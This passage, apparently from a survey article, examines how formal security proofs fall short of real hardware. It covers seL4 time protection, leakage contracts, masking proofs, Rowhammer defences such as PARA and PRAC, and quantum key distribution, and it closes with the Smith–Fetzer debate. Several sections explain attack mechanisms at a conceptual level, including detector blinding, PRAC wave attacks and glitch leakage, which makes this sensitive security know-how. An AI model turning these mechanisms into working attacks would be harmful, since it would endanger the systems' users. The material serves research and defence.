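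Ordinary processors can't fully support this design. x86 has no instruction that flushes only the first-level caches, so the kernel reads a block of memory the size of the data cache and follows a chain of jumps the size of the instruction cache. This clears the caches only if the processor replaces old lines in the order the researchers assumed, and Intel doesn't document the actual order. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that later tests on x86 and two Arm platforms found no instruction to reset many of the other parts inside a core. Software couldn't turn some of those parts off either. None of the platforms had a hardware mechanism for waiting until a fixed time.

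### An instruction that resets the core

Researchers at ETH Zurich worked with the seL4 group to add the missing instruction to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor core. The instruction, `fence.t`, resets all of the core's state that the ISA does not describe, then waits until a set minimum time has passed. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that it adds 0.4 per cent to the core's area and takes no longer than flushing the first-level data cache. The ETH Zurich team found that it closed every known timing channel on CVA6.

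Buckley and colleagues repeated the test of the kernel's own footprint on this core. The channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit with a shared kernel and 0.1 thousandths with separate kernels, the same as noise. They used a single CVA6 core running on an FPGA, a chip that can be configured to behave like a given circuit. CVA6 is much simpler than a desktop processor, so the result shows that full reset is possible but not what it would take on an Intel or AMD processor. The ETH Zurich team has since described a version of the instruction for faster, out-of-order cores.

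### Proving time protection

Heiser, Klein and Murray claimed in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that time protection could be proved for hardware that meets a suitable contract. If no two domains share any state, a proof only needs to show which state each domain can affect, without predicting how long anything takes.

The model is hard to extend because nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly how a program's memory accesses affect a processor. Processors reorder accesses, and manufacturers rarely publish how their caches choose which line to discard. seL4's original confidentiality proof dealt with uncertainty by removing every observable choice from the specification, but the verifiers can't specify choices that a processor makes internally.

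Buckley and colleagues therefore replaced the exact sequence of accesses with the set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might access on a domain's behalf. Their proof covers every possible sequence of accesses to addresses in the set. Including too many addresses does no harm as long as they all belong to the domain that is running:

physical(TA) ⊆ partition(d)

TA is the set of touched addresses, physical(TA) is the set of memory locations they refer to, and partition(d) is the memory that belongs to the running domain d.

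The model has three kinds of hidden state: state that the kernel can flush, state that it can partition, and the clock. To see how the argument works, compare two runs that differ only in a secret held by domain A, which runs before domain B:

1. While A runs, its secret may affect everything in the flushable state, A's part of the cache, and the time at which A's work ends.
2. All the addresses that A touches are in its own partition, so B's part of the cache is the same in both runs.
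3. At the switch, the flush puts the flushable state into one fixed condition, the same in both runs.
4. The kernel waits until a fixed time, so the clock is also the same in both runs.
5. B starts with the same visible state and the same clock in both runs, so nothing it can measure depends on A's secret.

Isabelle has checked the general version of this argument, which shows that a kernel prevents timing leaks in the model if it keeps to its partitions, switches domains correctly, and satisfies a slightly stronger version of the existing confidentiality property.

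Trying to write the proof exposed a flaw in the earlier design. In step 4 of the original switch, the kernel read shared data to bring it into the cache, and measurements on hardware had suggested that this worked. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads can reliably put a cache into a known state unless the verifier knows exactly how the cache replaces lines. They found that the kernel could give each domain its own copy of almost all this data. The only data still shared is a link to the next domain, which the kernel always reads in the same way.

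### What the proof still needs

Time protection shifts requirements from software to hardware. The flush has to reset everything, and its duration may depend only on state inside the core. The larger caches have to keep colours apart, so that access time depends only on addresses that compete for the same part of the cache. The wait has to be longer than the slowest possible switch, so the kernel's running time needs a proven upper limit. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists such a limit for an older processor, the ARM11.

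The model also has only one core and no hyperthreading (running two programs on a core at once). It omits the memory bus, the memory controller, and physical channels such as temperature and power. The proof would not rule out the clock-speed channel that the Hertzbleed researchers built.

Connecting the argument to seL4 itself has been slow. Buckley and colleagues added a record of touched addresses to the kernel's specification, where it changed on almost every memory access. This broke many older proofs that relied on reads leaving the state unchanged. By June 2026, after some repairs, Sison had counted more than 685 further breakages. The group has since switched to a method that fixes each domain's set of addresses in advance and requires a proof that the kernel's references never point outside it.

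Sison (2026) told the Isabelle Workshop in July that this proof was in progress for the abstract specification. The remaining steps are to extend it to the C code and then to the binary. The functional correctness proof also has a gap here, because a formal model of the TLB that covers how seL4 manages it is still an open problem.

Even a finished proof would at first cover only domains that never communicate, and most useful systems need some communication. Suppose domain S may send data to domain T through a shared page, but T must not send anything back. When T reads the page, it can push some of S's lines out of the cache. This slows S's next reads, which reveals to S that T has read the page. To prevent this, the kernel has to flush the shared part of the larger cache at each switch. Commercial processors offer no suitable way to do that, so the group is using Cheshire, a RISC-V platform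 built around CVA6 with a cache that software can partition and flush in parts.

### Contracts between hardware and software

Time protection relies on a few special operations. A more general approach is to state what a processor may leak whenever it runs any program. Guarnieri, Köpf, Reineke and Vila defined such hardware-software contracts in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). A contract gives each program P and starting state s a trace, which lists everything that the processor may reveal. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program P and all starting states s and t:

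contract(P, s) = contract(P, t) ⇒ hardware(P, s) = hardware(P, t)

hardware(P, s) is everything an attacker can observe when the processor runs P from s, such as the contents of the cache at each moment. Both runs start with the caches and predictors in the same condition.

The software verifier proves something about one program without considering the processor's internal parts:

public(s) = public(t) ⇒ contract(P, s) = contract(P, t)

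This is the constant-time property from earlier, with the contract deciding what goes into the trace. Putting the two statements together gives:

public(s) = public(t) ⇒ hardware(P, s) = hardware(P, t)

An attacker who knows only the public data can't learn the secret from anything in hardware(P, s). The software proof holds on every processor that satisfies the contract.

A contract also determines who has to fix a leak. In the Spectre example, the program checks `x`, rejects it and reads nothing from `array2`. Suppose the contract's trace lists only the addresses that the program uses on its correct path. The trace is then the same whether the secret byte is 84 or 85, but the processor speculatively loads a different cache line in each case. The processor breaks this contract, so its designers have to fix the leak.

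A second contract might also list the addresses used on mispredicted paths, and the processor may satisfy it. But the two traces now differ, with `array2[21504]` in one and `array2[21760]` in the other, so the program's proof fails until a programmer adds a barrier.

A contract that allows more leakage is easier for hardware to meet, but it makes software harder to prove secure. The prefetcher that the GoFetch attack exploits can reveal data that a program merely loads from memory, so a contract that is true of an Apple M1 would have to include loaded values in its trace. Almost no cryptographic program could be proved secure under that contract, because the program has to load its key.

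### Testing processors against a contract

Intel, AMD and Arm don't publish their circuit designs, so outsiders can only test their processors. Oleksenko, Fetzer, Köpf and Silberstein built a tool for this, described in *Revizor* (2022). It looks for a violation in four steps:

1. It generates a short random program and a set of inputs.
2. It runs the program in an emulator to work out the contract trace for each input.
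3. It runs the program on the real processor and records what an attacker could observe in the cache.
4. It searches for two inputs with the same contract trace but different observations.

Any such pair disproves the contract, unless the difference is noise. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered Spectre and two other kinds of attack without any instructions for finding them, and found several previously unreported variants.

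Oleksenko and another group of colleagues then extended the method to the boundaries between virtual machines, the kernel and ordinary programs. In tests of six x86 processors, reported in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), they confirmed many known leaks and found four new ones. Their report led AMD to investigate and disclose a group of flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks.

Testing with generated programs is better than waiting for someone to publish an attack, because it can find a flaw without specifying the kind of flaw in advance. But a test that finds no flaws rules them out only for the programs it generated and the observations it recorded. A tool that measures only the cache won't detect a change in clock speed.

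### Proving a contract about a circuit

If a processor is open source, a verifier can prove that its circuit code, written in a language such as Verilog, satisfies the contract. Zilong Wang, Gideon Mohr and colleagues did this first, with a tool called LeaVe, in *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (2023).

LeaVe compares two copies of the circuit that hold different secrets. It assumes that their contract traces are equal and tries to prove that an attacker sees the same thing from both copies at every clock cycle. To do this, it searches for relationships between the copies that hold at the start and remain true after each cycle, such as "this register always has the same value in both". The proof of security is separate from the proof that the processor computes correct results, and the complete guarantee needs both.

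Wang and colleagues verified three open-source RISC-V cores. All three are small designs that run instructions in order, so Spectre's long speculative paths don't arise on them. Proofs for out-of-order processors came later:

- Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, applied their method to several designs, including three out-of-order processors. It found attacks on insecure designs and completed proofs for some secure ones.
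- Dinesh, Zhu and Fletcher (2025), in *H-Houdini*, verified every size of BOOM, an open-source out-of-order RISC-V processor. The proofs took between 7 minutes for the smallest version and about 3 hours 20 minutes for the largest. Their tool verified Rocket, a simpler in-order core, in under 10 seconds.

The H-Houdini result identifies instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the values they work on, so that programmers can safely use them on secrets. This is narrower than a contract for whole programs, and it doesn't show that an arbitrary program is safe from Spectre on BOOM.

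Proofs about the circuit code itself would catch errors like most of those in Sancus, where the mathematical model differed from the code. But they assume that every transistor in the manufactured chip works as intended, so they don't cover Rowhammer or voltage faults. They also establish only the properties that someone chose to check, which may miss flaws that matter.

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence about the second gap. The researchers inserted bugs based on real flaws, such as a wrong condition or a missing case, into two open-source RISC-V designs. They searched for the bugs with industry-standard verification tools and ran a competition in which 54 teams searched for three months. Both the tools and the teams missed some kinds of bug. The researchers used a bug that no team had found to build a software attack that took over the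 whole system.

Verification tools have improved since 2018, and the contract proofs check every program at once, so a bug that causes a leak within the proof's scope couldn't go undetected in the same way. But a bug that lets a program write to protected memory might leak nothing that the contract covers. Finding that bug requires proving the processor correct.

### Proofs that allow faults

Some verifiers have included faults in the model itself. They describe which faults an attacker can cause, usually with a limit on their number, and then prove:

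for every allowed set of faults F with at most k faults: run(P, s, F) is secure

An ordinary proof is the case k = 0.

Rauzy and Guilley did this for RSA signatures in their 2014 proof about CRT-RSA. Of the three versions of the algorithm they examined, the unprotected one and one with a well-known early countermeasure failed. The third, with a later countermeasure, resisted every attack using a single fault, but resisted attacks using two faults only if the attacker could cause fewer kinds of fault.

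Thomas Dullien, one of the two researchers behind the Rowhammer attack on page tables, asked whether a whole program could survive an attacker's bit flip. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), he studied a small program that stores pairs of passwords and secrets and returns a secret to anyone who submits its password. The attacker can flip any one bit of memory, once.

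Dullien compared two versions of the program. The first keeps its entries in linked lists, where each entry contains the address of the next. By flipping a bit in one of these addresses, an attacker can make the program treat the wrong memory as an entry, and Dullien showed how to exploit this to obtain secrets. The second version keeps its entries at fixed positions in an array, and he proved that a single flip gives the attacker almost no advantage against it.

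The array is safer because it contains no addresses for an attacker to corrupt. Suppose each password is a random 32-bit number. If the attacker flips a bit in a stored password, the new password is just as hard to guess, with a chance of 1 in 2³² for each attempt. Flipping a bit in a stored secret damages the secret without revealing it.

Dullien's proof assumes that the attacker gets only one bit flip and cannot change the processor's registers or the program's instructions. Rowhammer attacks, including Mayhem and the one on `sudo`, have broken all three limits. Nobody appears to have extended a proof like it to a whole kernel. seL4 would be a hard case, since its page tables, capabilities and thread records all contain addresses.

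Other researchers have aimed only to keep secrets safe and have accepted wrong answers. Del Tedesco, Russo and Sands called this property fault-tolerant non-interference in 2014, and developed it in *Fault-Resilient Non-interference* (2016). In simplified form, it states:

public(s) = public(t) ⇒ output(P, s, F) = output(P, t, F) for every allowed set of faults F

A fault in public data changes both runs in the same way, and a fault in secret data must not affect the output of either. The researchers wrote a compiler for a small language, and the compiled programs keep this property on a simple processor. Unlike most work on fault tolerance, theirs doesn't assume that faults are rare, and covers attackers who aim them precisely.

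The guarantee doesn't help a program whose output is supposed to depend on a secret, such as one that signs messages with a private key. It also requires hardware that protects the program's instructions and program counter (the register that holds the address of the current instruction) from every fault. Ordinary DRAM doesn't protect instructions this way.

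## What happened to proofs that modelled the physics itself?

Some security proofs include premises about physics. Cryptographers have proved that masked circuits hide secrets from someone who measures their power use. Memory designers have proved that certain defences stop Rowhammer if flipping a bit takes at least a known number of activations. Physicists have used quantum mechanics to prove that two people can agree on a secret key over a line that an enemy controls. In all three cases, experiments later showed that real devices violated one of the physical premises, and the repairs have had mixed success.

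### Masking and the probing model

In the simplest form of masking, a device picks a random number r and stores a secret x as two shares, x XOR r and r. Every value of x XOR r is equally likely whatever x is, so an eight-bit share contains four 1 bits on average. An attacker who averages power measurements of one share therefore finds no difference between secrets.

To prove a whole circuit secure, cryptographers have to state what an attacker can measure. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner did this in 2003 with the probing model, in which an attacker can read the exact values on any d wires of a circuit but no others. In software, the wires are intermediate results. A circuit is secure in this model if:

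P(W = w | x) = P(W = w | x′) for every set W of at most d wires, every w, and all secrets x and x′

W stands for the values on the chosen wires. The condition extends noninterference to probabilities, so changing the secret must not change how likely the attacker is to see any particular values. Designers usually meet it by splitting each secret into d + 1 shares, because any d of them reveal nothing about the secret.

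A real attacker measures the noisy power use of a whole chip instead of reading individual wires. The probing model relies on noise to make combining measurements of d + 1 shares much harder than measuring one. According to *Masking Security Proofs* (2019), a survey, a model in which the attacker gets a noisy function of every value is closer to reality. Proofs in that model are difficult, so cryptographers prove most masking schemes secure in the probing model instead.

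### Two ways the mask comes off

The probing model assumes that one observation reveals one value. Suppose a register holds x XOR r and the next instruction overwrites it with r. The power that this takes depends on the Hamming distance (HD), the number of bits that change:

HD(x XOR r, r) = HW((x XOR r) XOR r) = HW(x)

The mask cancels out and leaves HW(x), the Hamming weight of x. If x is 11110110, six bits change whatever r is. Neither value in the register depends on x, so the program is secure against one probe, yet its power use at a single moment reveals the Hamming weight of x.

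In 2014, Balasch, Gierlichs and colleagues showed in *On the Cost of Lazy Engineering for Masked Software Implementations* that such transitions halve the number of observations a program can withstand, because each one can reveal two values at once. A program proven secure against four observations may withstand only two. Their measurements of handwritten and compiled code on two microcontrollers agreed with this.

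Glitches cause a similar problem in hardware. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output can switch several times before it settles. Take a circuit that computes x AND y using the shares x = x₀ XOR x₁ and y = y₀ XOR y₁. Part of the calculation is:

r XOR (x₀ AND y₁) XOR (x₁ AND y₁)

The random bit r hides the result. But if r arrives last, the wire briefly carries:

(x₀ AND y₁) XOR (x₁ AND y₁) = (x₀ XOR x₁) AND y₁ = x AND y₁

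If x is 0, this is always 0. If x is 1, it is 1 half the time, so the wire switches more often and the circuit uses more power on average. Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald showed the effect on a real chip in *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations* (2005). Their chip had one unmasked and two masked versions of the AES cipher, and glitches leaked information from the masked versions too.

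### The robust probing model

Hardware designers responded with masking schemes meant to tolerate glitches. *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* examined four families of these schemes and found that nobody had yet proved them secure for every security order d, or established whether their parts could be safely combined.

*Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (Faust, Grosso and colleagues, 2018) changed the probing model so that a probe on a wire can reveal every value that feeds into it, back to the last register, and a probe on a register can reveal both its old value and its new one. In this robust probing model, one probe on the output of the AND circuit reveals x₀ and x₁, so the attempted proof fails, as it should. A designer can fix the circuit by adding registers that make signals wait until r has arrived.

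Software can now check circuits against this model. *Automated Verification of Higher-Order Masking in Presence of Physical Defaults* describes one such tool. The model can be too strict, because some signals are stable and can't glitch. *aLEAKator* (2025) uses a relaxed version that accounts for this.

The robust model still limits the attacker to d probes. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) described a laser technique that captures the contents of all a chip's registers at once, so adding another share does not help. The technique requires physical access and laboratory equipment. The robust model also doesn't account for how noisy a device is, and extra shares add little protection if the noise is low.

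Many new proofs do not use the robust model. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for part of the hardware used in post-quantum cryptography, but only against an attacker who reads one wire per clock cycle. The proofs do not cover glitches or transitions. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) uses the same simpler model, on the grounds that most published attacks on this kind of hardware fit it. An engineer who relies on such a proof has to rule out glitches and transitions some other way.

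### Proofs that count activations

Many Rowhammer defences come with a proof that assumes no bit flips until a program has activated a neighbouring row at least a threshold of T times since the last refresh. The defence then only has to ensure that the memory refreshes a row's neighbours before that row reaches T activations.

The simplest example is PARA, which the researchers who first described Rowhammer proposed in 2014. Each time a program activates a row, the memory controller refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability p. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, use p = 1/150 for memory that can withstand 3,000 activations of each of the two rows beside a victim. To flip a bit, an attacker has to activate those rows 6,000 times in total without the controller selecting either one. The probability of this is:

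(1 − 1/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸

They chose p to allow about one failure per memory bank in 10,000 years. The calculation is correct if 3,000 is the right threshold.

In *RowPress*, Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed that the threshold depends on how long each row stays open. They tested 164 DDR4 chips from the three major manufacturers. When they kept a row open for 7.8 microseconds at a time, instead of the minimum of about 36 nanoseconds, a bit flip needed 17.6 times fewer activations on average. At 70.2 microseconds, the longest time the DDR4 standard allows, it needed 159.4 times fewer. At 30 milliseconds, far beyond the standard, one activation was enough in some cases.

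Applying the 17.6 figure to the PARA example gives:

6,000 ÷ 17.6 ≈ 341 activations, and (1 − 1/150)³⁴¹ ≈ 0.10

An attempt would succeed about one time in ten and take under 3 milliseconds. This estimate combines DDR4 measurements with a DDR5 threshold, so it only illustrates how sensitive the proof is to its premise.

The researchers also wrote an ordinary program that used RowPress on a DDR4 computer with built-in Rowhammer protection. The program read several parts of the same row, which made the memory controller keep the row open, and it flipped bits where conventional hammering could not. Fewer than 0.013 per cent of the cells that flipped under RowPress also flipped under hammering, so a factory test for one would miss nearly all the cells vulnerable to the other. As with Rowhammer, manufacturers already knew something about the problem. Micron had described it in patents under another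 name.

Yağlıkçı and colleagues proposed limiting how long a row may stay open and setting defences for a lower threshold. With both changes, PARA slowed programs by a further 3.6 per cent on average. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that every row in one manufacturer's newer chips is vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60 per cent in its older ones.

### A threshold that moves

Lowering the threshold works only if someone can measure it. DRAM standards do not specify it and manufacturers do not disclose it, so system designers have to measure it themselves. In *Variable Read Disturbance*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025) measured the same rows up to 100,000 times and found that the threshold of a single row changes unpredictably. In the worst case, a row's highest threshold was 3.5 times its lowest. One row showed its lowest value only after 94,467 measurements. Measuring every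 row in a single bank that many times would take about 29 days, and a lower value might still appear later.

In *DiscoRD* (2026), the same group tested a shortcut: measure every row once and use the lowest result, with a safety margin. Across 212 chips, the lowest threshold moved by at least 21 per cent over time. A 21 per cent margin prevented every flip they saw in 1,000 rounds of testing, but they concluded that a secure design probably has to tolerate some errors. In their statistical model, simple error correction alone would let through an uncorrectable error as often as every 14,000 hours. Regularly checking memory for errors, and adding a large margin for any row that had shown one, lengthened that interval to about 18 million hours. These are estimates for the chips they tested, so they can support a failure rate but cannot show that flips never happen.

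Threshold proofs also assume that only nearby rows are at risk. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) found in *ColumnDisturb* that opening one row can disturb cells along the same columns in up to 3,072 rows. A defence that refreshes only a few neighbours would leave the others unprotected. Most flips occurred only when the researchers waited longer than the normal refresh interval, but in one module some cells flipped after 63.6 milliseconds, just inside DDR4's 64-millisecond limit. The effect was stronger in newer chips.

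### Counting every row

PRAC, the per-row activation counting that Google favours, entered the DDR5 standard in April 2024. It works as follows:

1. Each row has a counter in extra memory cells, and the chip adds one to it whenever a program activates the row.
2. When a counter reaches a set value, called the back-off threshold, the chip sends the memory controller an alert.
3. The controller may continue normal work for up to 180 nanoseconds, enough time for three activations.
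4. The controller then pauses and gives the chip one, two or four periods of 350 nanoseconds to refresh the neighbours of heavily activated rows.
5. The chip cannot send another alert until it has received one, two or four more activations.

Steps 3 and 5 let an attacker keep hammering after an alert. In a wave attack, the attacker first activates many rows almost up to the back-off threshold and then raises them all together. Suppose the threshold is 32, the attacker has brought 1,000 rows to 31, and the chip deals with one row per alert. The attacker gets four activations for each row that the chip protects, so about three-quarters of the rows survive each round:

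1,000 × (3/4)²⁴ ≈ 1

After 24 rounds, one row is left with about 31 + 24 = 55 activations, so the back-off threshold has to be well below the number of activations that flips a bit.

In *Chronus*, Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2025) calculated the worst case for PRAC and found that designers can configure it securely if flipping a bit takes at least 20 activations. In *QPRAC*, Woo, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit of 22 for a design that refreshes four rows per alert, and 44 for one that refreshes a single row.

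Woo and colleagues also found that Panopticon, the design that inspired PRAC, is insecure under the rules JEDEC adopted. Panopticon puts rows that need mitigation in a queue. An attacker can fill the queue and then activate the target row during the 180 nanoseconds after the alert, so that the row is not added to the queue. With a four-row queue, the attacker could then activate the target more than 100,000 times before the next ordinary refresh. Woo and colleagues' own design keeps the most activated rows in the queue instead of the first to arrive.

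PRAC leaves a lot of room for error in the threshold. Taneja and Qureshi cite measured DDR5 thresholds of 5,000 to 12,000 activations. If RowPress reduced a threshold of 5,000 by 159.4 times, the average on DDR4, it would fall to about 31, still above the limit of 20. The largest reduction measured on DDR4, 363.8 times, would bring it to about 14, below the limit. Canpolat and colleagues found that PRAC slowed programs by an average of 9.7 per cent at the thresholds of modern chips and 81.2 per cent at a threshold of 20. Manufacturers would therefore have good reason to limit how long rows stay open instead of setting PRAC for the worst case.

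The security analyses don't cover that choice. Woo and colleagues exclude RowPress because limiting how long a row stays open can deal with it separately. Taneja and Qureshi exclude it for a similar reason. *PVAC* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) excludes both RowPress and ColumnDisturb.

*PVAC* found that ordinary refreshes also raise PRAC's counters, because refreshing a row activates it. In idle memory, the counters reach a back-off threshold of 64 in about two seconds. In the paper's model, the resulting alerts cut the available bandwidth from 92 to 21 per cent without any attacker. *JENGA* (2026) describes how refreshes that PRAC triggers can raise further counters, and uses this to attack systems that have to meet deadlines. Bits stay intact in both cases, but a program may have to wait too long for its data.

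Microsoft has put a different defence, Sigries, into its Azure Cobalt 200 processor. Sigries normally counts activations of the busiest rows with a small tracker. If too many rows are busy, it switches to random refreshes like PARA's. Its designers knew that this switch could be unsafe, and limited the danger to an hour a year for each section of a memory bank. They considered the switch back always safe.

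Taneja and Qureshi dispute this. Each mode is secure if a row enters it with no activations since its last refresh, but a row can leave the random mode with hundreds. They calculate that an attacker who hammers many sections in turn could cause a failure in about one second, compared with 13 years for PARA alone. They had to infer Microsoft's settings, which are unpublished, and they analysed the attack rather than carrying it out on a real server. They propose choosing the settings for both modes together so that the proof also covers switching between them.

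### Quantum keys and blinded detectors

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people create a shared secret key by sending single photons. In the best-known protocol, BB84, the sender encodes each random bit in a photon using one of two encodings, called bases. The receiver measures each photon in a randomly chosen basis. They then announce their bases publicly and keep only the bits where their bases matched.

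An eavesdropper who measures a photon has to guess the basis. Half the guesses are wrong, and a photon resent after a wrong guess gives the receiver a random result, which is wrong half the time:

½ × ½ = ¼ of the kept bits are wrong

The sender and receiver compare some of their bits and give up if they find too many errors. In 2000, Shor and Preskill published a simple proof that the remaining bits can yield a secret key if the error rate is below about 11 per cent. The proof relies on quantum mechanics instead of the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but it assumes that the equipment works as described.

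In most QKD systems, the receiver uses avalanche photodiodes. Engineers apply a voltage so high that one photon sets off a surge of current, which the system counts as a click. Bright continuous light lowers this voltage until single photons no longer register. The detector then clicks only when a pulse of light exceeds a certain power, P. An eavesdropper can use this as follows:

1. The eavesdropper shines bright light into the receiver's detectors to blind them.
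2. The eavesdropper intercepts each photon, measures it in a random basis, and sends the receiver a bright pulse with the same basis and bit, at a power of 1.5 P.
3. If the receiver chooses the same basis, the whole pulse reaches one detector. 1.5 P is enough for a click, and the receiver gets the eavesdropper's bit.
4. If the receiver chooses the other basis, the pulse splits between two detectors. Each gets 0.75 P and neither clicks.

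The receiver treats the missing clicks as lost photons, which are common in optical fibre. The eavesdropper already knows every bit the receiver records, and the error rate doesn't rise.

By 2008, researchers had shown how to control one type of single-photon detector with bright light (*Controlling an actively-quenched single photon detector with bright light*). In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010), Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could use bright light to fully control the detectors in two commercial products, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ's QPN 5505, and concluded that an eavesdropper could break both systems completely. In 2011, Gerhardt and colleagues built a complete eavesdropper for a research system on a fibre link in Singapore and copied the whole key without being noticed.

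The first repairs were patches. Researchers at Toshiba argued that correctly configured detectors were not vulnerable, which the attackers disputed. Another patch monitors the current through the detector, because blinding light raises it. *Hacking single-photon avalanche detector in quantum key distribution via pulse illumination* (2020) describes an attack that got past such a monitor by blinding the detector intermittently with pulses instead of continuous light. The pulses caused some errors, but at a rate the paper describes as reasonable.

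### Removing the detectors from the proof

Other researchers changed the protocol so that its proof no longer depends on the detectors. In measurement-device-independent QKD, which Lo, Curty and Qi proposed in 2012, both people send photons to a station between them, which measures the photons and announces the results. The key stays secret even if an enemy runs the station. The proof still assumes that both people's light sources work as described.

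Device-independent QKD removes that premise too. The two devices share pairs of entangled particles, and the users test them with what physicists call a Bell test. In each round, each device receives a random setting, 0 or 1, and answers +1 or −1. With E(a, b) as the average product of the two answers for settings a and b, the users compute:

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1)

Devices that only follow instructions prepared in advance can't push S above 2, while quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83. The closer S is to that maximum, the less anyone else can know about the answers. Acín and colleagues turned this into a formula in 2007. Against an attacker who treats every round separately and in the same way, the number of secret bits per pair is at least:

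1 − h(Q) − h((1 + √((S/2)² − 1)) / 2)

Q is the error rate between the users' bits, and h is the binary entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin toss. With no errors and S at its maximum, each pair yields one secret bit. If S falls to 2, the formula guarantees no secret bits. Later proofs extended the result to more general attacks.

Device-independent QKD is much slower than ordinary QKD. In 2022, Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford used pairs of trapped ions to produce the first complete device-independent key. The 95,628-bit key took about eight hours to produce over a few metres, a rate of roughly 3 bits per second. Ordinary QKD systems commonly produce thousands of bits per second over tens of kilometres. The same year, a group in Munich met the security condition with atoms 400 metres apart, but its entangled pairs formed too slowly to yield a usable key in a reasonable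 time.

Device-independent proofs still assume that quantum mechanics is correct, that the settings are random and independent of the devices, and that the users can authenticate their messages. The users also have to count the rounds in which a device gives no answer. In 2011, Gerhardt and colleagues used blinded detectors to fake a Bell test in which users discarded those rounds.

The proofs also assume that nothing secret leaves the users' laboratories except through the protocol. Barrett, Colbeck and Kent showed in 2013 that a malicious device could remember one key and leak it through the public messages of a later session. An ordinary computer also has to process the key, and Hertzbleed and GoFetch show that a computer's timing can reveal secrets.

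Government agencies have generally advised against relying on QKD. The US National Security Agency does not support using it in national security systems unless its limitations are overcome. The agency argues that hardware and engineering limit real systems to less security than physics allows in theory. It also notes that QKD needs special equipment and doesn't authenticate the sender. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre declined to endorse QKD for government or military use in 2020. In 2024, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies said in a joint paper that QKD suited only niche uses and that moving to post-quantum cryptography should take priority. The European Union is nevertheless funding a QKD network.

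### How the three cases compare

| | Masking | Rowhammer thresholds | Quantum key distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise that failed | One observation reveals one value | A flip needs a fixed number of activations | Detectors respond only to single photons |
| From proof to published failure | 2003 to 2005 | 2014 to 2023 | 2000 to 2010 |
| Main repair | Robust probing model (2018) | Shorter row open time, lower threshold, error correction | Protocols that do not trust the detectors |
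| How the repair has fared | Covers glitches and transitions; laser imaging exceeds its limit on probes | Later measurements found moving thresholds and disturbance along columns | Patches failed; the new protocols avoid detector attacks but have seen little use |

The dates are only a rough guide to how hard each failure was to find. Manufacturers had noticed the effect behind RowPress before 2023, and researchers had controlled detectors with light two years before they broke commercial systems.

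The robust probing model has fared better than the Rowhammer thresholds, partly because designers can identify the effects it covers from a circuit diagram. They can see which signals feed into a wire and which value replaces another in a register. Nobody can work out a DRAM row's threshold from its design, and the row's past behaviour doesn't determine its future threshold.

Device-independent QKD tests its main premise while it runs. If someone tampers with the devices so that S falls too low, the users get no key. Masked circuits and PRAC have no comparable test. A masked circuit keeps working while it leaks, and PRAC counts activations without measuring how much charge the neighbouring cells have lost.

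## Is the gap a fault that can be fixed, or a limit on what proof can show?

The gap is both. People who verify software can correct an error in a model once someone finds it, and they have done so many times. But no proof can show that a model matches a physical machine, because that is a claim about the world, which people have to check by observation. Philosophers and computer scientists argued over this in the 1980s, long before anyone published a Rowhammer or Spectre attack.

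### A model that left out the moon

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar had in fact picked up echoes from the rising moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proving the warning software correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers write a program and its specification from the same model of the world, and a proof of correctness shows that the program satisfies the specification. If the designers forgot the moon, it is missing from both, and the proof succeeds anyway. Smith wanted computer scientists to say that such a proof shows "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

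Some gaps in a specification are easy to close. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers whose product is C. If C is 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 satisfies it, but that is not what the designer wanted. The designer can forbid 1 and, if the program then returns −1 and −14, forbid negative numbers too.

Other gaps involve a list of exceptions with no obvious end. Smith imagined a contract for a refrigerator that has to stay between 3 and 6 °C. A good refrigerator would break the contract if its owner unplugged it, put a running toaster inside it or spun it at 10,000 revolutions per minute. People rely on common sense to exclude such cases, and Smith thought it impossible to list them all. The seL4 proofs similarly assume that the owner runs the hardware within its operating conditions.

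Smith saw a proof as extra insurance at best, and put more trust in long experience of using a system. Such experience is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about attacks. Memory vulnerable to Rowhammer worked well enough for manufacturers to sell it for years, because ordinary programs rarely cause the bit flips.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare wrote that people could, in principle, work out everything a program does from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), published in the *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that "program" can mean either an algorithm (an abstract object that people can prove theorems about) or something that makes a physical computer behave in a certain way. In the second case, he argued, people can only learn how the computer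 behaves from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

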